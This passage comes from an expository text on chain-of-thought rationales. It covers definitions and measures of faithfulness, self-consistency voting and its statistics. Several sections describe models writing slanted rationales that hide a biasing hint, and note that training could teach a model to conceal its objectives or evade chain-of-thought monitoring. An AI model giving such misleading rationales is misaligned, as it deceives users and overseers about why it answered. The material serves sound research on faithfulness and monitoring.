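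The fixed function suits short answers that a parser can find. For longer outputs, Phan and colleagues suggest keeping p(a | q, r) as a probability distribution. If r is an outline and a is a summary of a text, many summaries fit the same outline, and the model should spread its probability over them. The same often applies to reasoning models, because the rationale rarely determines the exact wording of the reply.

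## Does the factorisation assume that the rationale explains the answer?

No, the factorisation holds for any text r, so it does not show that a rationale is the reason for an answer. That conclusion needs a further assumption, usually that the question influences the answer only through the rationale. Ordinary language models can violate this assumption, and even when it holds, the rationale can leave out what decided the answer.

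### Screening off

In symbols, the extra assumption is

p(a | q, r) = p(a | r)

Under this assumption, the question adds nothing to a prediction of the answer once the rationale is known. Statisticians say that r *screens off* q from a. The factorisation becomes p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) · p(a | r), and its diagram is the chain q → r → a, without the arrow from q to a that Dohan and colleagues included.

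*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training models to answer from their rationales, defines a chain of thought as faithful when the rationale r screens off the question from the answer. The question can still matter a great deal to the answer, but only through r. If the cafeteria starts with 33 apples instead of 23, the answer should change because the working changes, to 33 − 20 = 13 and 13 + 6 = 19. If the answer changed to 19 while the working still ended in 3 + 6 = 9, the model would have used a shortcut from the question to the answer.

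The assumption also appears in the notation of papers that don't need it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write r → a for each sampled output, with no arrow from the question q, and describe the rationale as "only used to reach the final answer". But their models generated the rationale and the answer as one text, with the question in the input throughout. The method then takes a vote over the answers, which works the same way whether or not the answers also depend directly on the question.

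It is less obvious than it seems what p(a | r) means for a model that always has q in its input. One meaning is an average over all the questions that could have led to this rationale:

p(a | r) = Σ_q p(q | r) · p(a | q, r)

The distribution p(a | r), which is a weighted sum of p(a | q, r) over the questions that could have led to the rationale, can differ from the distribution that the model produces when it is given the rationale without the question. Suppose a rationale begins by restating the question in full, so that only one question could have led to it. The sum then has a single term, and p(a | r) equals p(a | q, r) even if the rationale has no effect on the model's answer. Deleting the question might still change the answer.

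Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer writes the answer, it uses internal states that it computed at each token of the rationale. Those states depend on the question as well as the rationale, so information about q can reach the answer through them even if no word of r expresses it. *CASE* counts this as influence through the rationale, although a person who reads only the words cannot see it.

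### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split the requirement on a rationale into three conditions. Two of them use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Other capital letters stand for quantities that vary from one question to the next.

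- *Sufficiency*: H(A | R) is low. Someone who knows the rationale is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(Q; A | R) is close to 0. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is H(A | R) − H(A | Q, R), the further drop in uncertainty when the question becomes known as well. It is exactly 0 when the rationale screens off the question.
- *Necessity*: changing the rationale changes the answer.

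The first two describe how often questions, rationales and answers occur together. Transcripts cannot establish necessity, however many we collect, because it depends on what would happen if someone intervened.

Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, and small examples support this in every direction except from sufficiency to completeness. A model might work out the answer from the question alone and write a correct derivation next to it. The rationale is then sufficient, because it contains the answer, but not necessary. If a model answers yes or no at random, whatever its input, its rationales are trivially complete, since the question gives no information about the answer, but they are neither sufficient nor necessary. A rationale that ends "so the second option is right" may be necessary, if the model would have chosen the first option after reading "first".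 It is neither sufficient nor complete when the second option differs between questions.

Perfect sufficiency, however, implies completeness. Entropy is never negative, so I(Q; A | R) can't be larger than H(A | R), and if the rationale leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the question has none left to remove. In practice, a rationale can still be measured as sufficient without being complete, because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model. If a rationale argues clearly for 9 and the original model then answers 27 because of a hint, the reference model will be quite certain of 9, even though the original model answered 27.

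### Three cases that separate screening off from explanation

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that recommends option B in half of the prompts and option C in the other half, and the model always chooses the hinted option.

In one version, the model writes the same general discussion of the options whichever hint it received. Someone who reads only the rationale has to guess between B and C, so H(A | R) is 1 bit. Someone who also reads the question knows the answer, so H(A | Q, R) is 0 and I(Q; A | R) is 1 bit. The measure therefore detects this shortcut. Jia and colleagues introduce their framework with a failure of this type, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the rationale stays nearly the same.

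In another version the rationale is *slanted*. The model argues for whichever answer the hint recommends and never mentions the hint. Anyone who reads the rationale can predict the answer, so H(A | R) and I(Q; A | R) are both 0, and the rationale completely screens off the question from the answer. Yet a reader who sees the argument for B never learns that the model would have argued for C if the hint had recommended C.

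The last case has no hint. The model must say which of Lyon and Paris is a capital in one question, and which of Turin and Rome is in another. Both times it writes the same *pointing* rationale: "The first city is not a capital, so the second option is right." It answers Paris to the first question and Rome to the second. If the two questions are equally common, H(A | R) is 1 bit and I(Q; A | R) is 1 bit, the same values as for the shortcut. But nothing is hidden here, because the model and the reader both need the question to look up the name of the second city.

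| Rationale | H(A \| R) | I(Q; A \| R) | Does it leave out what decided the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, while the answer follows the hint | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| Slanted towards the hinted option | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| Pointing to the second option | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Mentions the hint and openly follows it | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

All four combinations occur, so screening off is neither sufficient nor necessary for a rationale to give the reason for an answer.

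The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument with different examples in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). For an easy question, the model may settle the answer as soon as it has processed the question. The rationale can then accurately describe that earlier computation, even though the answer doesn't come from the rationale. Screening off is therefore not necessary for a rationale to be accurate. It isn't sufficient either, because a rationale could appear to argue for an answer on one ground while its wording encodes a different argument, which the model then uses.

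In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) were more doubtful about rationales written after the conclusion is already guaranteed. They called such reasoning post-hoc and saw no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. The two positions are compatible. A rationale may still be an accurate transcript when the answer doesn't depend on it, but a correct answer is then no evidence of its accuracy.

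In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), a biasing cue changed the answers and also slanted the rationales to fit, though the rationales never mentioned the cue. For example, when the cue favoured calling a normal sentence about a footballer implausible, the rationale included the made-up claim that the sentence's wording was uncommon in soccer. nostalgebraist had described the rationales as staying roughly constant, and a commenter named Reed corrected this.

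nostalgebraist accepted the correction and replied that the diagram q → r → a is ambiguous. Its nodes can stand for literal strings of text or for the information that the text conveys. With literal strings, a slanted rationale fits the diagram, because the words of r are enough to fix a. With information it doesn't, because the hint affects the answer and is not among the considerations in the rationale. Reasoning encoded in the choice of words also fits the diagram for strings and fails it for meanings.

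A rationale that ends with its own answer, as Phan and colleagues' fixed function requires, satisfies screening off trivially because the answer can be read from it. *CASE* describes a similar danger in training. If a model has to produce the answer from the rationale alone from the start, it may learn to write rationales that just reveal the answer. A useful test of screening off therefore has to remove the closing line or alter the input.

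### Two interventions

Observations from a single question can't test screening off. Because q never varies, it carries no information about the answer, so I(Q; A | R) is automatically 0.

Collecting many ordinary questions may do little to show whether a model computes its answer from its rationale. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show why with arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For the question 2 × 9 − 19, the rationale is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96, since −1 wraps around to 96. One model might compute the answer from the rationale, which they call stepwise reasoning. Another might compute it from the question without using the rationale, which they call skip-step reasoning. As long as every rationale is correct, both models give the same answers and fit the training data perfectly. Their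 answers differ only when someone changes the rationale. If it is changed to 20 − 19, the stepwise model answers 1 and the skip-step model still answers 96.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point about models that fill in a structured intermediate result, such as a marking scheme, before they decide. Even when the decision agrees with the structure, the model may have reached it by a shortcut that happens to give the same result.

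So a test has to alter one of the model's two inputs and hold the other fixed. There are two such interventions:

- *Replace r and keep q*: compare p(a | q, r) with p(a | q, r′), where r′ is a different rationale. If the answer stays the same whatever r′ is, the rationale is not necessary.
- *Replace q and keep r*: compare p(a | q, r) with p(a | q′, r), where q′ is a different question. If the answer changes, the question has an influence that bypasses the rationale.

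Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use both to divide up the effect of a hint. Let q be the question without the hint and q* the question with it, and let r and r* be the rationales that the model writes for each. Four combinations are possible, and the quantity of interest is the probability of the hinted answer. Here are some invented values:

| | Rationale r, written without the hint | Rationale r*, written with the hint |
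|---|---|---|
| Question q, without the hint | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Question q*, with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The *natural direct effect* is the gain from adding the hint to the question while keeping the rationale unchanged, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The *natural indirect effect* is the gain from swapping in the other rationale while keeping the question unchanged, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. They needn't add up to the total effect, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, because the hint may add less once the rationale already favours the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava measured an indirect effect above zero in small models with hints that the rationales never mentioned, so slanted rationales do occur in practice.

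Neither intervention exposes a slanted rationale, though. If the hint is removed from the question but the slanted rationale stays, the model may still choose the hinted option. If a different argument replaces the rationale, the answer changes. Both results look like good behaviour. The interventions test how the model uses q and r when it writes a, but the omission happens earlier, when the hint influences which rationale the model writes. Finding the omission requires running the model with and without the hint, comparing the rationales, and checking whether the one written with the hint acknowledges the hint.

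The interventions can also make a sensible model look unfaithful. In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, a machine takes control of a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and lets go just as they are about to name the most common language in Paris. Someone who then says "French" is telling the truth, but the test that replaces r counts them as unfaithful because they contradict their supposed reasoning. Similarly, a model with a replaced rationale has received words that it would hardly ever write itself, so its response may reveal little about its usual rationales. When a commenter put the story to a range of 2024 models, most answered French, while Claude 3 Opus answered Italian every time.

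### What authors mean by faithfulness

Nearly everyone agrees that a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model behaved, but people disagree about how to measure this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this definition is incomplete. To score faithfulness, one also has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They prove that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

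Their examples come from an older literature in which a "rationale" is a selection of words from the input. "Sufficiency" there differs from the sense used here and means the drop in the probability of the model's prediction when the model receives only the selected words. If a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 chance of being negative and the phrase "dull and overlong" alone 0.80, the sufficiency score is 0.10, and lower is better. Measuring it requires deleting text and rerunning the model, whereas H(A | R) is a property of the text and the answers.

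Recent papers on chains of thought build quite different things into the word:

- *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact: the computation that the rationale describes caused the answer, as opposed to features that the rationale omits or some other computation. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning, but nobody can observe it directly.
- *RFEval* (2026) asks for two things that a tester can check. The rationale and the answer must take a consistent position throughout, and altering the reasoning must have an effect.
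- Wang, Alazali and Zhong distinguish a version based on consistency, in which the rationale and the answer both match the correct working, from a stricter one in which the answer also follows the rationale when someone alters it.
- The hint test, which Zaman and Srivastava criticise, counts a rationale as faithful if the hint changed the answer and the rationale mentions the hint.

The slanted rationale meets some of these definitions but not others. It meets the definition in *CASE* because the answer depends only on r, and it can meet the one in *RFEval* because its argument is consistent and affects the answer. It fails the hint test and, on a natural reading, the definition in *SIFT*, because it omits the feature that decided the answer.

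The hint test can measure whether a rationale mentions a hint or whether it depends on one, and a rationale can do either without the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares classifiers that look for a mention with a judge that looks for dependence. It finds that the choice has a large effect on the results, and warns against comparing scores from papers that used different classifiers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes the earlier steps in a rationale that the model relied on from those that logically support a later step. Reliance is a property of the model's behaviour, which conditional mutual information can measure over many examples, while logical support is a property of the text. In the cafeteria problem, the line 3 + 6 = 9 supports the answer 9 whether or not the model relied on it.

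### The stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*

The best-known argument for a demanding standard is by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They hold that a rationale without further checks is not enough to explain a model's answer. For them, a faithful explanation is a correct *causal abstraction* of the model's computation, meaning a simplified description that keeps the causally important parts and relates them correctly. They break this down into four criteria:

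- *Causal relevance*: each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion really depends on the stated reasoning, and not on an ulterior motive.
- *Completeness*: the rationale discloses all the critical causes of the answer.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logical correctness.

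Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion is stronger than the condition of the same name in Jia and colleagues' framework. Barez and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm and whose perimeter is therefore 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may copy it into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the sum came from. The rationale contains the answer, so I(Q; A | R) can be 0, in which case the rationale is complete in Jia and colleagues' sense. It is still incomplete for Barez and colleagues, because it doesn't disclose that the false line decided the answer.

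The criteria have changed since the paper first appeared in July 2025. In that version, Barez and colleagues defined a faithful rationale as one that is "both procedurally correct and accurately reflects the decision process". That made soundness part of faithfulness, which is odd, since a model that reasons badly and reports its reasoning accurately has given a faithful report. In the 2026 version, they concede that soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they still call the four criteria jointly necessary. These statements conflict, and the definition by causal abstraction is the better guide to what they mean.

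Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how many researchers treat the rationale as an account of the model's computation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much their claims relied on this assumption. In the 2026 version of the study, 21.7% relied on it for their methods or for safety claims, including 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems. The first version reported about 25% overall and 17 of 27 for autonomous systems, so the estimates depend considerably on how one sorts the papers. The domain figures also come from small samples.

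### The case for asking less of a rationale

Zaman and Srivastava object that this sort of standard, at least as the hint test applies it, mistakes an incomplete rationale for an unfaithful one. A transformer does many things in parallel, so a rationale, which is a single sequence of text, has to leave some of them out. A rationale that omits the hint may therefore still be correct about everything it includes. They describe two ways this could happen. The model may use several routes to the answer, only one of which involves the hint, and the rationale may describe another. Or the model may use a single route that depends on the hint, and the rationale may leave that part out.

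Their distinction is useful, but it excuses some omissions more than others. Leaving out a route does little harm if the model used several and the reported one would have led to the same answer anyway. But if the hint was the only reason the model chose B, a rationale that lists other reasons is wrong about why it chose B, even if each sentence is accurate.

nostalgebraist's reason for asking less is that people don't meet the standard either. A difficult decision depends on a great many factors, some of them outside a person's awareness, and nobody expects a human explanation to list them all. Barez and colleagues consider this objection and reject it for three reasons. Human experts in critical fields can be checked against documents and licensing, while users often accept rationales without any such check. Training can, deliberately or not, teach a model to hide its objectives, which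 is not how people normally learn to explain themselves. And researchers may inspect a model's internal states, whereas law and morality forbid doing this freely to people. The last reason shows that a higher standard is feasible for models, but not that every use of a rationale requires it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a rationale to report every internal computation, and they accept that a rationale whose steps all contribute to the answer is worth having even if it leaves some causes out. They consider a rationale that conceals the effect of a bias actively misleading, but they call one that omits a memorised shortcut "lossy, not false" and still useful after validation. The research organisation METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), asks only whether a rationale contains enough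 information for monitoring, and its experiments suggest that it might.

Whether a rationale needs to explain the answer depends on what the reader wants to do with the rationale. A student who wants to learn how to solve the cafeteria problem needs only a correct derivation, whether or not the model used it. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a case where the model's actual reasons matter. When a lender in the United States refuses someone a loan, the law requires a notice with the principal reasons for the decision. A notice that gave sound reasons for refusing but left out the one the model had acted on would defeat its purpose.

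## How is the sum over rationales estimated when a model answers?

A model can sensibly return the answer with the highest marginal probability, which is a sum over all possible rationales. There are far too many rationales to add up one by one. The sum also can't be shortened by computing shared parts once and reusing them, as some sums of this size can, because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text so far. If two rationales differ only in their first word, the network still has to process both in full. In practice, people estimate the sum from a single rationale or from a few dozen.

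### One rationale

Greedy decoding uses only one rationale, so in the cafeteria example it would follow the misreading of 20 as 2 and return 27. That rationale isn't always the most probable one, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, and a probable first token can have only improbable continuations.

Sampling one rationale and then one answer at temperature 1 gives a draw from the marginal answer distribution, so each wrong answer appears with its marginal probability. If the right answer has a marginal probability of 0.9, a single sample is wrong one time in ten.

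### A vote over many rationales

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a vote over m sampled answers:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th sample ended in the answer a and 0 otherwise, and argmax picks the answer with the largest total. Each sample ends in a with probability p(a | q), so the share of samples that end in a equals p(a | q) on average. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one made from random samples, and *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes self-consistency in these terms. With more samples, the shares approach the marginal probabilities, and the vote settles on the most probable answer.

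When two answers are close, this can take a long time. In the cafeteria example, one sample returns 9 with probability 0.54, a vote of five with probability 0.58, and a vote of 101 with probability of about 0.80. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a general guarantee. If p₁ is the probability of the likeliest answer and p₂, p₃ and so on are those of the others, a vote of N samples picks the likeliest with probability at least

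1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

where the sum runs over the other answers. For the cafeteria probabilities, 0.5415 and 0.4585, the formula guarantees 95% only from about 870 samples. (About 390 are enough in fact, because the bound is loose.) If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, it would guarantee 95% from 36 samples.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and averaged their results over ten runs. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 56.5% with one greedy rationale to 74.4% with the vote. The other models also improved, although the smallest, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten samples. For PaLM, they sampled at temperature 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens, so their vote estimated the marginal of this modified distribution.

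The vote also helped on some tasks where writing a rationale had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task of Camburu and colleagues, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with one greedy rationale and 88.4% with the vote, so relying on a single rationale seems to have caused the loss. Other ways of getting several answers worked less well. LaMDA solved 17.1% of GSM8K with one greedy rationale, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the examples in its prompt, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled rationales.

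### Weighting the samples by their probability

A model can also compute the probability of each output it wrote, so counting all outputs equally seems to waste information. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of using these probabilities, and the table gives PaLM's accuracy in per cent for each. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems.

| How each answer was scored | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
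|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy rationale, no scoring | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Number of samples (the vote) | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of the samples' probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Sum, adjusted for length | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Average of the samples' probabilities | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Average, adjusted for length | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

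The adjustment for length replaces the probability of the whole output with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that these adjusted values were nearly the same for every sample, so weighting the votes by them gave almost the same result as the plain vote. They concluded that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning its probabilities did not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

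Poor calibration explains why the adjusted weights add nothing, but not why the raw probabilities do so much worse than no weights at all. There is a simpler reason, which Wang and colleagues don't give: weighting counts each probability twice. A probable output already comes up more often among the samples, and the weight then rewards it again. Without weights, the expected score of an answer is the sum of p(r, a | q) over rationales, which is the marginal. With weights, it is

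Σᵣ p(r, a | q) · p(r, a | q) = Σᵣ p(r, a | q)²

In the cafeteria example, the expected score of 9 becomes 0.0225² + 0.2940² + 0.2250² = 0.138, and that of 27 becomes 0.4275² + 0.0060² + 0.0250² = 0.183. The order reverses because squaring favours the single most probable rationale, which leads to 27, over the two fairly probable rationales that lead to 9. Better calibration would not fix this. The effect is more extreme in real outputs, because the probabilities of long texts differ by many orders of magnitude and one sample can outweigh all the others. That may be why the summed probabilities scored 59.9% on GSM8K, close to the score of a single greedy rationale.

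The averages divide each answer's total weight by the number of samples that reached it, which removes the count that estimates the answer's marginal probability. After the adjustment for length, the weights are also nearly equal, so the averages give almost no basis for choosing between answers.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) gives the general rule. If each sampled output is weighted by p^(α−1), where p is its probability, the vote approaches the answer distribution that sampling in proportion to p^α would give. Weighting by p itself is the case α = 2. This is an instance of importance weighting, a standard correction for samples that come from the wrong distribution. Each output's weight is the probability it should have had divided by the probability it did have. If a sampler produced the misreading half as often as the model would, each misreading should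 count twice.

Yang and colleagues tested whether sharpening the distribution in this way helps a vote. They drew eight outputs for each vote, replacing ordinary sampling with power sampling, which approximates sampling in proportion to p^α, at α = 4. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Sharpening often raised the total probability of correct outputs but still made the vote worse, because the strongest wrong answer gained even more probability. They did better with weights that depend on an output's rank among the samples for that question and level off near the top, so that no single output dominates.

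Discarding samples also biases a vote. *HyPER* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stops unpromising rationales early to save computation, so the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample. The final vote weights them by length and confidence. These weights are chosen to find correct answers and don't restore the marginal, but the whole method beat earlier ones by 8 to 10 points on average with 25–40% fewer tokens.

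### How quickly the error shrinks

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. They treat the share of votes for an answer as the model's confidence in it, and measure the squared distance from 1 if the answer is correct and from 0 if it is wrong. Assuming that each of the n samples independently gives the answer with a fixed probability p, the expected error is

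p(1 − p)/n + (p − 1)² for a correct answer, and p(1 − p)/n + p² for a wrong one.

The first term is the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second is the model error, which more sampling does not reduce. For the answer 9 in the cafeteria example, the estimation error is 0.050 with five samples and 0.006 with 40, while the model error stays at 0.21. This measure concerns confidence rather than which answer wins. With enough samples, a vote would return 9 every time despite the model error.

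Zhou, Tan and colleagues reduce the estimation error faster by adding up the probabilities of the distinct rationales that led to each answer, so a repeated rationale counts only once. In the cafeteria example, this method returns 9 with probability 0.99 from 21 samples, against about 0.65 for the vote, because the samples need to include each of the two good rationales only once. They show that the error of this estimate falls exponentially with the number of samples, but that the advantage disappears when the probabilities are very small.

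Free-text rationales usually have small probabilities. When no rationale repeats, adding up the probabilities of distinct rationales is the same as summing raw probabilities, which did badly in Wang and colleagues' table. In Zhou, Tan and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method matched the vote's best accuracy on the MATH benchmark with 32 samples instead of 64, but it did not reduce the number of samples needed on two harder sets, MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench. Discarding improbable rationales first improved the method. Its average accuracy over four sets was then 26.1%, against 24.8% for the vote, and most of the gain came from MathOdyssey.

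### Answers that are too long to vote on

Voting requires answers that a program can match. Two pieces of code can do the same job with different variable names, and a vote over their exact text would count them as different answers.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, sample many rationales and write a single answer from all of them. They start from the marginal p(a | q), the probability of answer a to question q summed over rationales, and raise it to a power K. This puts more weight on the likeliest answers and approaches the majority vote as K grows. For a whole number K, p(a | q)^K is the probability that K independent runs all give the answer a. So they sample K rationales and write one shared answer token by token. For each possible next token, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives it after each of the K rationales, then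 rescale the products to add up to one. Rescaling at every token makes this an approximation.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, do nearly the same thing, but average the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Averaging logits and multiplying probabilities differ only in how strongly they sharpen the result. Neither estimates the marginal itself, as the plain average of p(a | q, r) over the sampled rationales would. If the model has written each of the three cafeteria rationales once, the plain average gives 9 a probability of 0.64, averaging the logits gives 0.74, and multiplying the probabilities gives 0.96.

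Both methods help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 29.6% with one sample, 30.9% with a vote of 32, and 34–35% with the shared answer of Arzhantsev and colleagues. On MATH-500, where answers are short and a program can check whether two expressions are equal, the vote was still slightly better, with 93.2% against about 92.6%. Wang, Du and colleagues report that the same Qwen3 model scored 7.6 points higher on LiveCodeBench's hard problems than it did with a single rationale.

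### Answer distributions partway through a rationale

The same sampling can start from an unfinished rationale. Give the model the question and the first k tokens of a rationale, let it finish many times, and count the answers. This estimates

pₖ(a) = Σ p(rest of r | q, first k tokens) · p(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over all the ways the rationale could continue. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, call the sequence p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on an answer-distribution trajectory. It begins at the marginal, when none of the rationale exists yet, and ends at p(a | q, r), when all of it does. In the cafeteria example, the probability of 9 starts at 0.54. If the model writes "23 − 20", it jumps to 0.98, and if the model writes "23 − 2" and stops reading the number there, it drops to 0.05. Averaged over everything the model might write,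 it stays at 0.54.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues estimated these trajectories for sixteen models on four sets of questions. They sorted the results by whether the right answer was ahead at the start, in the middle and at the end. In a "rescue", the right answer starts behind and takes the lead during the reasoning, while in an "escape" it starts ahead and loses the lead. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns, and rationales from the same model on the same set of questions varied more than the models differed from one another.

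The entropy of each pₖ is a summary that takes less computation to estimate, and it measures how uncertain the model's answer still is. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimated it from five completions after every step of a rationale, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On GSM8K, answers were right 93.2% of the time when the entropy never rose from one step to the next, and 81.7% of the time otherwise. On MATH-500 the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. In a pilot with 300 problems, the total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. Zhao estimates that the method takes about an eighth of the computation of a 40-sample vote, but votes of only three or five samples were sometimes slightly better at identifying reliable answers.

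Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more probable. A model that gives 9 a probability of 0.8 and 27 a probability of 0.2 has the same entropy as one with those probabilities swapped, so a rescue can leave the entropy unchanged.

### Errors that the samples share

A vote finds the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the misreading in the cafeteria example had a probability of 0.55, and the two good rationales 0.25 and 0.20. The correct answer, 9, would then have a marginal probability of 0.45, so one sample would be right 45% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 samples would be right only about 16% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. For two small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions.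 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also cites work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

Agreement between samples is still a useful sign of correctness, and Wang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated. But it does not show whether the rationales are faithful, under any definition in use. The vote discards the rationales, so a sample whose working ends in 27 but whose answer is 9 counts as a full vote for 9. If a hint in the question decides the answer, every sample may follow it and give a different argument for that answer, and the vote will be unanimous.

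### How much a vote still adds

Models have improved so much since 2022 that sampling several rationales now adds little on the old tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample and 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from twenty samples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this is not quite the same method. I think the title undersells the MATH-500 result, because the extra samples removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, though on a test this easy that is only a handful of problems.

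*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the best comparison, because it includes two Qwen3 models that each ran with thinking on and off. Wrong answers were more alike with thinking in all ten comparisons of model size and test. On MATH-500, for example, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with thinking and 38% without. Across eight models on the same test, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors from both reasoning and non-reasoning models, although more similar errors should make voting less effective. The vote added only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to correct.

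Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by signals of confidence, such as the length of the output or the model's own judgement of its answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had reported that such weights reduce the number of samples needed. None of Althoubi's 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than the plain vote with eight samples. The weights changed the result in only 1.5% of cases.

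Voting has produced larger gains for reasoning models under tight token limits, but much of that gain probably came from having more chances to finish a rationale. Arzhantsev and colleagues found that a vote of 32 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.5% to 93.2% when each output was limited to 8,192 tokens, and from 28.5% to 60.2% when the limit was 2,048. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, and the reasoning models scored about 95% or more with a single sample.

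*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested overriding the vote through further reasoning by the same model, running a program, or reasoning by a different model. The tests used three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Each method can correct a wrong vote but can also replace a right one. Asking a different model could improve a weaker model's answers, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

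## Why can writing a rationale improve the answer at all?

Sampling many rationales helps only if writing a rationale can improve the answer, and it is not obvious why it would. The model writes r with only q as input, so r can't contain information that q and the model's parameters lack. In principle, a perfect model of p(a | q) would gain nothing from writing r, as Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write short rationales while it processes web text. Given the cafeteria problem, a perfect model would put nearly all its probability on 9 before writing any rationale.

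The gain must therefore come from the limits of real models. One limit is computational, because a network does a fixed amount of sequential work before each token and some problems need more. The other is statistical, because the training data may link the question to an intermediate fact, and that fact to the answer, but never the question directly to the answer.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result at each position. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but only later layers can use its results, so the number of layers limits how many steps that depend on one another fit into one pass. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it.

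A ball is in position 2 of a row of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. Each step depends on the one before, and a rationale that tracks the ball reads 5, 1, 1, 3. To write each number, the model needs only the ball's previous position and one swap. The order of the swaps matters, since exchanging the first two would leave the ball in position 5 at the end, so the model can't combine them in any order as it could the terms of a sum.

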